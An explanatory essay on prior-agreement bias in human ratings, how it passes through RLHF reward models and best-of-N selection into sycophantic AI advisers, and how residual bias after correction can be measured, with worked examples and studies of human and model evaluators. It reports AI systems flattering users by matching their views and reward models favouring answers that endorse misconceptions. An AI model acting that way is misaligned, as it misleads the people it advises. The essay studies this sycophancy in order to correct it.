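# Measuring the prior-agreement bias that remains after correction

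## What is prior-agreement bias, and how do people try to correct it?

Prior-agreement bias is the tendency to rate advice higher than its quality warrants because it matches what the evaluator already believed. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in people reading evidence on contested social questions. It has recently become important in practice because developers train AI advisers partly on people's ratings, and if those ratings favour agreement, the advisers learn to agree.

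Suppose an official in a labour ministry favours a higher minimum wage, and an AI adviser supplies two memos, one recommending an increase and one recommending against it. The memos are equally sound in the quality of their evidence, the care of their reasoning and the amount of doubt they admit. The official gives the first memo 8 out of 10 and the second 6. In this example the official is the evaluator, the person or model whose ratings are in question. The first memo is congenial advice, since its conclusion agrees with the official's prior view, and the second is uncongenial. The two-point difference is prior-agreement bias. A colleague who opposes the increase might well reverse the scores.

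The bias is visible in this example only because the memos are equally sound by assumption. A real ministry cannot be sure of that, even after it sees the results. Say the ministry raises the wage, and four years later the poorest households earn more. They might have earned more anyway, or gained even more without the increase. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, used the example of a skin cream to explain this problem to some of their participants, who were staff of the World Bank and of Britain's aid department. Rashes sometimes heal and sometimes worsen on their own, so researchers have to compare patients who used the cream with patients who did not. A ministry that sets one national wage has no comparison group, so it never sees what would have happened under the rejected option. Even a good estimate of the effect would not fully settle how good the memo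 was, because advice can turn out well or badly however carefully it was prepared.

Other kinds of AI output are easier to score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) contrasts human preferences with verifiable rewards, such as unit tests for programs or checkers for proofs, which tie the score directly to correctness. No such check exists for a memo on the minimum wage, so developers rely on people's opinions of it.

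### How a rating becomes a training signal

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a rater comparing two answers to the same request and recording which is better. These labels become the targets for the rest of training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if something systematically alters what raters prefer, the change can carry over into the learned reward.

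Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score. They choose the scores so that the difference between two answers predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the rule is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

where r is the score. Two answers with equal scores should split the raters evenly. If raters pick the congenial one of two equally sound memos 60% of the time, the scores that fit best put it about 0.4 ahead. Nothing marks that 0.4 as the product of agreement. In training it counts for exactly as much as 0.4 earned by better evidence.

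What the reward model learns also depends on who the raters are and what the requests reveal about their views. If most raters favour higher minimum wages, it may learn to prefer memos that recommend them. If raters on both sides write their own requests, and the wording shows their views, it can learn a more general rule: score an answer higher when it agrees with the person asking. Researchers call an adviser sycophantic if it favours answers that agree with the person asking.

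In the last step developers push the adviser towards high-scoring answers. The strength of the push is the optimisation pressure. In the formulation that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

average r − (1/β) × drift,

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. A large β makes drift cheap and the pressure high. Developers can also apply pressure without any further training, through best-of-N: they draw N answers from the model and keep the one with the highest reward. Suppose N is 2, and the two drafts are the official's two memos, equal in everything except that 0.4. Best-of-N returns the congenial memo every time, although raters chose it only 60% of the time, so a mild preference in the ratings can come out as a strong one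 in the adviser's behaviour.

### The evidence that people rate this way

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave 48 Stanford undergraduates two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. One study found a deterrent effect and the other did not, and the experimenters varied which research method went with which finding. After reading the results, the method and some criticisms, the students rated how well the researchers had done each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study an average of 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the pro-deterrence study −2.1 and the other −0.3.

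The result has held up better than the conclusion for which the experiment is famous. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found gaps of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents, against 3.1 and 1.8 in the original. They reject the further claim that mixed evidence drives the two camps apart. The original experiment had no control condition, and when Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence, both camps moved in the direction of the evidence. This matters less for a training signal, because a reader can learn from a memo and still mark it down, and the reward model receives only the mark.

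A more difficult objection comes from Benoît and Dubra (2016), who argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even genuine polarisation is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence. Similarly, someone with good reason for a belief has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts it, so part of a gap in ratings like the one among the Stanford students may be warranted. This is why the definition includes the words "beyond what its quality warrants", which make the bias much harder to measure than a simple difference between two scores.

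The bias seems to arise from uneven scrutiny. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, search harder for refutations, and then judge those arguments weaker. The faults they find may all be real. The official who marks down the memo they disagree with may only have failed to look for equivalent faults in the other memo.

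Professional training does not remove the effect. Banuri and colleagues gave their officials a table of figures and asked which conclusion it supported. When the figures were labelled as being about skin cream, 65% answered correctly, compared with 45% when the same figures were labelled as a study of minimum wages. The officials' views on inequality predicted who answered incorrectly only in the minimum-wage version. The effect does not appear everywhere, though. *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* found that citizens were more likely to follow advice when it fitted group stereotypes, but a sample of 1,345 civil servants showed no such pattern. The researchers suspect that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made the civil servants wary.

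Sharma, Tong and colleagues linked the bias to AI training data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had used for training. They had a language model compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a regression to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers. The researchers also wrote requests based on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception to a correction without explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation,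 the model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the false answer in 45% of cases.

This is good evidence that preference data favors agreement with the user. It is less direct evidence of prior-agreement bias, because nobody asked the raters what they believed. A companion test with human raters deliberately used raters other than the people who held the misconception. These raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

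In later experiments, the people who held the beliefs also judged the chatbots. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that participants regarded chatbots that agreed with their politics as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 3.73 out of 5 for trust, against 4.26 for the default model, which had no special instructions. It also scored lowest for respect and satisfaction. The study could not separate disagreement from tone, so some of the penalty may have been for sounding cold. Versions told to be more agreeable than the default were rated no higher than the default.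 On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default.

Approval also affects which advisers people keep using. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from several AI advisers, then chose advisers for new tasks. Between the two stages, their preferences shifted towards advisers whose recommended decisions fitted their values.

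### The families of correction

A correction is any procedure meant to remove prior-agreement bias from ratings, or from a reward model trained on them. The simplest kind hides the conclusion. Evaluators grade a memo's evidence and reasoning with the recommendation blacked out, or with neutral labels in place of political ones. Work by Christensen and Moynihan on Danish local politicians gives some reason to expect this to help. The politicians were good at picking the better-performing service provider from depoliticised figures, but when the figures were politically charged, their accuracy depended on whether the answer suited their beliefs. However, a policy memo is harder to disguise than a table of figures.

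A second approach lets evaluators see the conclusion but averages the scores of evaluators with opposing views. If the official scores the two memos 8 and 6 and the opposing colleague scores them 6 and 8, both memos average 7. The biases cancel only when they are the same size. Averaging the scores of the two camps of Stanford students, for instance, still leaves the pro-deterrence study 0.65 points ahead.

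Developers can instead adjust ratings for each evaluator's prior opinion on the question, which they ask for before showing the advice. They estimate across many ratings how much a score rises with agreement, and subtract that amount. If an evaluator scores memos they agree with two points higher, developers would take two points off each of those scores. The method relies on evaluators reporting their opinions honestly, and on developers being able to tell how much of the two-point difference was undeserved.

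Debate aims to improve how the evaluator's material is scrutinized. Two people or two AI systems argue opposing cases in front of the evaluator, so that an opponent with every reason to look for faults points them out in a memo the evaluator agrees with. Sharma and colleagues list this kind of debate as a possible remedy for sycophancy. Evidence from ordinary discussion, which is less adversarial, is encouraging but limited. Banuri and colleagues had aid-department economists answer the table question alone and then again in 39 pairs. Accuracy rose by 12%, but the economists were also seeing the question for the second time.

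The last group of corrections changes the reward model rather than the ratings. Shapira and colleagues derive an agreement penalty, a deduction from the score of answers that endorse the user's stance. They make it just large enough that training doesn't increase how often the adviser agrees with false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues tried a cruder edit, adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the reward model scores. Best-of-N selection with the edited model produced somewhat fewer sycophantic answers than with the original. An idealised scorer that always scored truthful answers higher did far better than the original, so the edit had removed only part of the problem.

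### Why a correction needs its own test

Attempts to correct prior-agreement bias can fail outright. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan tested whether having to justify their evaluations makes people read policy figures more evenly. Politicians resisted this correction more than the public did and, according to the summary in *Biased by Design*, were more likely to become more committed to beliefs at odds with the evidence.

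A correction can also go too far, which is called overcorrection. If the bias adds two points to memos that agree with the official and developers subtract three, the reward model learns to penalize agreement even when the advice is right. An adviser trained with that reward model would argue against the official's minimum wage whatever the evidence showed.

Bias that remains after a correction can be hard to notice because average ratings may not show it. Suppose evaluators still rate mistaken congenial memos a point too high and, out of caution, rate correct congenial memos a point too low. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and congenial and uncongenial advice receive the same average rating, but evaluators still accept bad advice when they agree with it. Equal averages would not prove that the correction worked, since one side's memos may really be better. A test has to measure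 the residual agreement effect, which is the unwarranted difference in rating left after the correction. To do this, experimenters need some knowledge of the advice's quality that does not come from the ratings.

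## What should remain after a perfect correction?

After a perfect correction, evaluators should rate congenial and uncongenial advice the same only if the two kinds are equally good. Suppose an official who knows the subject well reviews memos. Of the memos that agree with the official, 70% are correct, compared with 40% of those that disagree, as one would expect if the official's views rest on good evidence. The official accepts 80% of correct memos and 20% of incorrect ones, whichever side they take, and so accepts 62% of the congenial memos and 44% of the uncongenial ones. This 18-point difference contains no bias. To close it, a correction would have to make the official reject some correct memos because they agree or accept some incorrect ones because they disagree.

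### Four standards

Let R be an evaluator's rating, which may be a score, a yes-or-no acceptance or a probability that the advice is right. The target just described is the absence of a raw gap:

average R (congenial) − average R (uncongenial) = 0.

A more careful standard compares like with like. It requires no truth-conditioned gap, which means that two equations must hold:

average R (congenial, correct) = average R (uncongenial, correct)

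average R (congenial, incorrect) = average R (uncongenial, incorrect).

The official with the stack of memos has a raw gap of 18 points and no truth-conditioned gap.

Another possibility is to look at how evaluators change their minds. Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after the evidence should equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In logarithms, an evaluator who updates correctly satisfies

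log odds after − log odds before − log likelihood ratio = 0,

and anything other than zero is a departure from Bayesian updating.

The last standard ignores individual evaluators. Trainers usually combine many ratings into one label, Y, and the reward model learns only from that. The requirement is then

average Y (favoured side, correct) = average Y (other side, correct),

with a matching equation for incorrect advice. The favoured side is the majority view among the raters or, where requests reveal people's views, the view of the person asking.

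Psychologists have long used versions of the first three. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, MacCoun (1998) lists the ways to show that a judgment is biased. Researchers can compare it with other people's judgments or with the truth, or they can show that the judge relied on information that should not count or neglected information that should. He points out that when two judges disagree, we cannot tell from the disagreement which of them is wrong, and both may be. The pooled label matters only because someone intends to train a model on it.

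### Two people who reason correctly and still disagree

People with no bias can still show a truth-conditioned gap, even though this measure allows for real differences in quality. For example, a believer might give a policy a 0.7 chance of working, and a doubter 0.3. Each sees one signal, such as a pilot study's finding, that is right 75% of the time. Both know how reliable it is and apply Bayes' rule. The likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so a favourable signal multiplies each person's odds by 3 and an unfavourable one divides them by 3.

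| | Before | After a favourable signal | After an unfavourable signal | Average if the policy works | Average if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Doubter | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

When the policy works, the signal is favourable three times in four, so the believer's average credence is 0.75 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 0.4375, or about 0.77. The doubter's is 0.45. A memo recommending the policy is correct in this case, and the believer gives it 0.31 more credence than the doubter does. The gap is the same size when the policy fails. Neither person has made a mistake, so a truth-conditioned gap does not by itself prove irrationality.

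The size of the gap depends heavily on what experimenters record and how good the evidence is. If they record only whether each person thinks the policy more likely than not to work, the gap disappears, because the signal is strong enough to move both people across 50%. A signal that is right 65% of the time is too weak to move either of them across, so the believer always accepts the memo, the doubter never does, and the gap is 100 points. Five independent signals of the original quality shrink the original gap by more than half, with averages of 0.90 and 0.76 for a policy that works.

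### Is it an error to judge evidence by what one already believes?

The believer and doubter disagree about the policy. In many experiments, participants instead judge how good the evidence is, and it seems more clearly wrong for a prior view to affect that judgment. The best-known test on scientists is Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). In one experiment, as MacCoun describes it, Koehler instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues in participants, then showed them studies of low or high quality. They rated studies higher when the results fitted their new beliefs, especially if those beliefs were strong.

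Koehler then mailed an invented report of a telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. The reports varied in their results and in their quality, such as how well the experimenters had randomised the trials and separated the sender from the receiver. According to a blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, and both groups gave better ratings to reports that agreed with them. The tendency was somewhat larger among the sceptics, but only about 40 of them replied and the difference was marginally significant. MacCoun adds that Koehler found scientists endorsing norms such as disinterestedness, so on this reading they fell short of their own standard.

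The Bayesian defence is that a surprising result is a reason to suspect the study. Suppose the 75% signal comes from a field in which half the studies are sound and always right, while the other half are flawed and right only half the time, by chance. A believer who reads that the policy works should think the study 58% likely to be sound. If the same study had reported that the policy fails, the figure would be 38%. The figures are reversed for the doubter. A sceptic about telepathy could give much the same reason for suspecting an experiment that seems to demonstrate it.

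This defence weakens as the evaluator sees more of the method. If a report contained everything that bears on its soundness, the result would be no further evidence of soundness, and any effect of agreement on the quality rating would be an error. Koehler's reports described their methods, so the dispute is over how many hidden flaws a reader could reasonably suspect.

The defence does not cover one further mistake. In a passage that MacCoun quotes, Lord and colleagues said that their students' main failing was using unevenly evaluated evidence to strengthen the belief that had justified the unevenness, rather than the uneven evaluation itself. In the example, a believer who reads one favourable and one unfavourable study should finish at 0.7, where they began. If they let their belief decide how far to trust each study, and then update as if that trust had come from somewhere else, they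 count their prior twice and finish at 0.80.

Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, put the defence in general form. In their model a voter has a best guess μ about how corrupt a politician is, with variance σ₀², and then receives news x with variance σ₁². The Bayesian's new guess is

μ + (x − μ) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²).

Unlike a Bayesian voter, a biased partisan discounts unwelcome news, reading x as αx, where α is less than 1. Either kind of voter may still disagree with opponents after the news. Bayesians can start from different guesses, trust the source to different degrees, or judge by different criteria, as when one party cares more about equity and the other about efficiency. To tell the two models apart, researchers have to check whether the news has the same effect on people who were equally uncertain beforehand and trusted the source equally. Gerber and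 Green accept that biased learning happens, but conclude that most studies said to demonstrate it either fit the Bayesian model or cannot distinguish between the two. Even polarisation is not enough to show bias, since Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, agree with Benoît and Dubra that it can be rational.

Studies that hold the prior fixed are therefore more informative, and some of them find bias. Gerber and Green describe an experiment by Kunda (1987), who selected coffee drinkers and non-drinkers with roughly equal prior opinions about the harms of coffee. Women who drank coffee were still less convinced by evidence that it harmed women. Different starting beliefs cannot explain that result, although the cause was the women's stake in the answer and not a prior view.

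In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) controlled the prior directly by telling evaluators what share of the men and of the women in a pool of job candidates had scored above a bar on a maths and science test. Evaluators had to decide whether individual candidates had scored above the bar, and could buy up to five noisy signals about each one for five cents apiece. They were more likely to misjudge strong candidates from the weaker group. This is a truth-conditioned gap, and an accurate prior would produce part of it. But evaluators also classified candidates with a 60% prior as above the bar 6 percentage points more often when the rate for the other sex was 40% than when it was also 60%. The other group's rate is no evidence about the candidate, so those 6 points are unwarranted. Evaluators who had to look at all five signals made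 mistakes 16% of the time, compared with 25% for those who chose how many to buy.

### Why a trainer may remove even a rational prior

Even a rational evaluator's ratings are not necessarily safe to train on. Suppose people rate answers to their own requests, and believers choose between a memo for the policy and a memo against it. They pick the memo in favour with a probability equal to their belief that the policy works, which is 87.5% after a favourable signal. In the Bradley–Terry model, the scores that fit these choices differ by the log odds of 0.875, or 1.95. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the sum of 0.85 from the believers' prior and 1.10 from the evidence. For doubters, the prior contributes −0.85 instead, so the difference is only 0.25.

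If the requests show which camp the person asking belongs to, the reward model can learn to give the same memo, backed by the same evidence, a reward of 1.95 with one person and 0.25 with the other. With the weaker signal, which is right 65% of the time, the evidence adds only 0.62 and the prior outweighs it. An adviser trained to maximise that reward would tell each person what they already thought, whichever way the evidence pointed, even though every rater had reasoned correctly.

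Such an adviser harms even a perfectly rational user. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a Bayesian user who tells a chatbot their current hypothesis and gets back examples that fit it instead of examples drawn from the world. The user treats these examples as independent evidence. Averaged over many users, the conversation leaves the probability of choosing any given hypothesis unchanged, but each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis they named.

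They also ran an experiment in which people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 (all three numbers are even) while a chatbot supplied more examples. Among the 504 people who gave a final answer, 29.5% found the rule when the examples were random sequences that obeyed it, 8.4% when the chatbot chose examples to fit their guesses, and 5.9% with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. Nobody trained these chatbots on the ratings of rational believers, so the experiment supports only the claim that matching people's views does harm. Only the arithmetic above supports the claim that rational ratings would teach an adviser to match people's views.

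Removing the prior would also remove useful knowledge. A doctor who marks down a memo recommending a discredited treatment, for example, is using what they know. The damage comes from the part of the prior that varies with the person asking. A doubt that nearly all informed evaluators share changes the reward by the same amount whoever asks, so a trainer has much less reason to remove it.

A trainer could keep the varying part out by asking evaluators for a likelihood ratio, which does not contain it. *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that scientific papers should report likelihood ratios instead of posterior probabilities, which require a prior. The trainer would ask how much more likely the evidence in a memo is if the policy works than if it does not, and the believer and the doubter would both answer 3. Their ratings of the quality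 of the evidence would still differ, because even a rational believer thinks a study is more likely to be sound if it supports their view. Real evaluators may also let their views influence the ratio.

### Finding the unwarranted part without knowing the answers

All of this is easy to compute when the signal's reliability is assumed, but the reliability of a memo on the minimum wage is unknown. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) developed two measures of sycophancy in language models that do not require correct answers. They tested them on questions such as how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether people in a given country would find it acceptable.

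To get the first measure, they ask a model for the probability of an outcome in three versions of the same prompt. One version mentions nobody's opinion, another adds that a named third person believes the outcome will occur, and the last replaces that person with "I". Some movement from the first version to the others may be warranted, since an opinion can be evidence. But the user's opinion should count for no more than a stranger's, so the unwarranted part is

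log odds (user's opinion) − log odds (third person's opinion).

The subtraction assumes that the user is no better informed than the stranger. It could also miss some sycophancy, because a model may take the mention of a stranger's opinion as a hint about the user's own.

This user effect appeared in all six models with reported results, all of which are small or now old. With direct questioning, it ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama 3.2 model, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 52% and 76% respectively. Separating the user effect from the rest of the shift made a large difference. When the user stated an opinion, GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.40, all of which a simple before-and-after test would have attributed to sycophancy, but 0.32 of that shift also appeared when the opinion was a stranger's. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the stranger's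 opinion had almost no effect, while the user's moved it by 0.62.

The second measure checks whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. The researchers ask for the probability of the outcome X before the evidence E, and for the probability of the evidence if X is true and if it is false. From these they calculate the answer that the model should give:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))].

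The Bayesian error is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between this figure and the model's answer. For GPT-4o-mini, a user's opinion changed the overall error by only −0.01. That average combined a rise of 0.10 in cases where the model had already moved too far towards the outcome and a fall of 0.10 in cases where it had not moved far enough. The rise is partly arithmetic, because raising an estimate that is already too high must increase the error. Even so, the example shows that agreement can improve an answer by accident. A more serious limitation is that the models were inconsistent even without a user's opinion. GPT-4o-mini's error was already about 20 percentage points in that case, so most of the measured error has nothing to do with agreement.

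Atwell and colleagues also tried correcting the smallest Llama model by fine-tuning it on its own most consistent answers. How well this worked depends on the standard used. With direct questioning, the user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total shift fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. When they sampled each answer five times, the total shift rose from 0.51 to 0.77. The corrected model had nearly stopped favouring the user over other people, largely because it now deferred to other people as well. A variant that trained the model to prefer the more consistent of two answers reduced the total shift under both methods of questioning.

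If the evaluator is a model, researchers can apply these methods almost directly. With people, they can keep the information the same and change only the direction of the conclusion, which should not matter, as in the Stanford experiment. They can also ask people for the same probabilities before and after a memo and compare the departures from Bayes' rule for congenial and uncongenial advice. But a person who has just stated a prior may stick to it to be consistent, whereas a model can answer each version with no memory of the others, so with people it is safer to assign the versions at random among those with similar priors.

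Checking people for consistency can miss bias that enters before they update. An official who scrutinises opposing evidence more closely, as Edwards and Smith's participants did, may sincerely conclude that it is weak, report a likelihood ratio close to 1, and then update on it perfectly. To detect this bias, researchers need a likelihood ratio from another source, such as evaluators with no view on the question or a signal whose reliability the researchers set themselves.

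### Which standard for which use

The fair standard for judging an evaluator is no departure from Bayesian updating, with the strength of the evidence fixed independently. Under this standard, the doubter isn't penalized for starting at 0.3, but a believer who counts their prior twice is. A truth-conditioned gap is easier to measure because it requires only the correct answers, not everyone's probabilities, but it is only a reason to investigate an evaluator and doesn't prove bias. The raw gap is useful only when experimenters have made the two sets of advice equally good, for example by reversing the conclusion of a single memo.

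A training signal should be judged by the gap in the pooled label, whether or not the evaluators were rational. That gap depends on who is in the pool. If 70% of raters are believers, correct memos for the policy get an average of 0.67 and equally reliable correct memos against it get 0.55. With equal numbers of believers and doubters, both get 0.61 and the pooled gap disappears, although every rater still scores the two kinds of memo differently. Equal and opposite biases would cancel too, so a pooled label with no gap is no evidence that the evaluators are sound.

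Balancing the pool does not help when people rate answers to their own requests. The label then stays 0.31 higher for correct advice that agrees with the person asking, however many believers and doubters take part. Trainers therefore have to compute the pooled gap separately for every group that the reward model could recognise from the request. They also have to separate correct from incorrect advice, which requires questions with known answers.

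## What do questions with known answers reveal?

A known-answer item is a test question whose answer the experimenters know and the evaluator does not. Experimenters can use such items to sort advice into four cells, according to whether it is correct and whether it is congenial, meaning that the evaluator agrees with it. They can then calculate the truth-conditioned gap from the share of advice that evaluators accept in each cell alone.

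### Building a four-cell test

Good items are hard to find. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) started with COVID-19 claims that experts had labelled true or false by checking them against journal articles. They used the language model GPT-4o, and then their own judgment, to select claims that met four conditions: reliable sources could settle the claim, people's beliefs might affect how they judged it, its wording did not give the answer away, and the false version was as believable as the true one. They also dropped vague claims and claims that would go out of date, which left 121. The true answers should also favour each side about equally often. Otherwise one side will seem to have better judgment only because more of the facts in the sample suit it.

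Experimenters have to record the evaluator's prior before showing any advice, preferably as a probability. Otherwise they cannot tell which advice agrees with what the evaluator already believed, or whether the advice contributed to a correct final answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who consulted a chatbot on factual questions outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. Longer conversations were associated with worse answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the gain came from people answering what they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest, which requires no skill at judging advice.

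A coin flip should decide which side the adviser argues for. A competent adviser left to choose would mostly argue for the right answer, so there would be almost no wrong advice to study, and an evaluator who accepted everything would look accurate. The drawback is that people who suspect half the advice is wrong may read it more warily than they would read a real adviser's.

### One adviser

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and chose 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. In each session, a judge read a claim, called it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In consultancy sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser then argued over three rounds for a side chosen at random, and the judge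 could ask questions. In debate sessions, two GPT-4o advisers argued opposite sides. After the arguments, the judge answered again. The researchers removed incomplete and hurried sessions, which left 448 of each format.

The consultancy results fill all four cells. Rahman and colleagues report how often judges' final answers were right. When the consultant argued for the wrong side, a judge who ended up right had rejected the advice, so the acceptance rate is 100% minus the judges' accuracy.

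| Consultant's advice | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 89.6% (135 sessions) | 81.1% (90 sessions) |
| Uncongenial | 74.7% (83 sessions) | 50.7% (140 sessions) |
| Gap | 14.9 points | 30.4 points |

Judges accepted congenial advice more often whether it was right or wrong, and the gap was twice as large for wrong advice. If we treat sessions as independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the gap are about 4 to 26 points for correct advice and 19 to 42 for wrong advice, but the true intervals are probably wider because each judge took part in several sessions. Mainstream judges did particularly badly with congenial advice, accepting 91.2% of it when it was correct and 90.7% when it was wrong. Their approval therefore gave almost no indication of whether the consultant was right, though the 90.7% figure is based on only 43 sessions.

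An evaluator can accept wrong advice for two reasons, which signal detection theory separates. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes it as a framework from sensory psychology that distinguishes the ability to tell true from false from a general readiness to answer "true". In the usual model, each piece of advice strikes the evaluator as more or less convincing, correct advice is more convincing on average, and the evaluator accepts anything above a threshold. Let H be the acceptance rate for correct advice and F the rate for wrong advice, and let z turn a rate into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

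discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A discrimination of zero means that a judge cannot tell right from wrong, and a negative threshold means that they lean towards accepting. For congenial advice, discrimination is 1.26 − 0.88 = 0.38 and the threshold is −1.07. For uncongenial advice, discrimination is 0.67 − 0.02 = 0.65 and the threshold is −0.34. Judges' threshold was therefore 0.73 standard deviations lower for advice they agreed with. They also seem to have been worse at telling good advice from bad when they agreed with it, but this is much less certain, because the 0.27 difference in discrimination is about the size of its standard error, whereas the shift in threshold is roughly five times its standard error.

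Research on political news also finds that agreement mainly shifts the threshold for calling a claim true. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that people were readier to call a headline true if it suited their ideology, but this had no credible effect on how well they told true headlines from false ones. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, agreement with a politician's statement had an effect of about 0.66 on overall belief. It had a small positive effect on discernment, about 0.08, so people were slightly better at judging statements from their own side.

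The difference between threshold and discrimination matters for choosing a correction, because subtracting a fixed amount from every congenial rating changes only the threshold. Suppose a developer did this to Rahman and colleagues' judges until both thresholds stood at −0.34. If the difference in discrimination is real, the judges would then accept about 70% of correct congenial advice and 75% of correct uncongenial advice, but 56% of wrong congenial advice and 51% of wrong uncongenial advice. With equal numbers of correct and wrong items, the overall acceptance rates for congenial and uncongenial advice would be nearly equal, so these differences would be visible only if the rates for correct and wrong advice were reported separately.

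### How much of the gap is bias?

Rational evaluators can show a truth-conditioned gap too, but this experiment has a more specific problem because the researchers could randomise the consultant's side but not the judge's initial belief. Among sessions with a correct consultant, the congenial ones are by definition those where the judge began with the right answer, and the uncongenial ones are those where the judge began with the wrong answer. The two groups probably differ in how hard the claims were and how much the judges knew.

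A hypothetical judge with no bias shows how much this could matter. Suppose the judge knows the answer to a quarter of the claims and never changes those answers. The judge guesses on the rest, then follows the consultant 70% of the time, whichever side the consultant takes. This judge's initial answer is right on 62.5% of claims, close to the 61.4% in the experiment. The judge knows 40% of those right answers and guesses the other 60%, but guesses all of the wrong ones.

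When the consultant is correct, the judge accepts 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82% of congenial advice and 70% of uncongenial advice. When the consultant is wrong, the judge accepts 70% of congenial advice and 0.6 × 70% = 42% of uncongenial advice. The gaps between congenial and uncongenial advice are 12 and 28 points, compared with 14.9 and 30.4 in the experiment. Discrimination is 0.39 for congenial advice and 0.73 for uncongenial advice, which is also similar to the real judges' results. The real judges may not have reasoned this way, but we can't rule it out from the table alone.

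Experimenters can reduce the problem by comparing judges on the same claim, which removes differences in difficulty but not in knowledge. Using invented or unpublished findings removes most of that knowledge. The most thorough solution is to create the prior and assign it at random, as Koehler did when he instilled beliefs about fictitious issues. Beliefs created in a laboratory may be weaker than those people already hold, so such a test could miss a bias that matters in practice.

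### Two advisers

Debate is one proposed correction for prior-agreement bias. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single consultant. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the latter was not statistically significant. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better with debate. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports a 4 to 10% advantage for debate across the two subjects.

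Some of this advantage may have come from the debate judges, who were more practised and more carefully selected. All 68 judges took part in consultancy first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

Greater accuracy also does not show that debate reduced the agreement effect. When both sides are present, accepting the correct adviser means rejecting the wrong one, so the four cells merge into two, one for judges who began right and one for judges who began wrong. Rahman and colleagues give enough detail to work out both cells for mainstream judges.

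| Mainstream judges | Began right, ended right | Began wrong, ended right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 64% | 42% | 22 points |
| Debate | 87% | 43% | 43 points |

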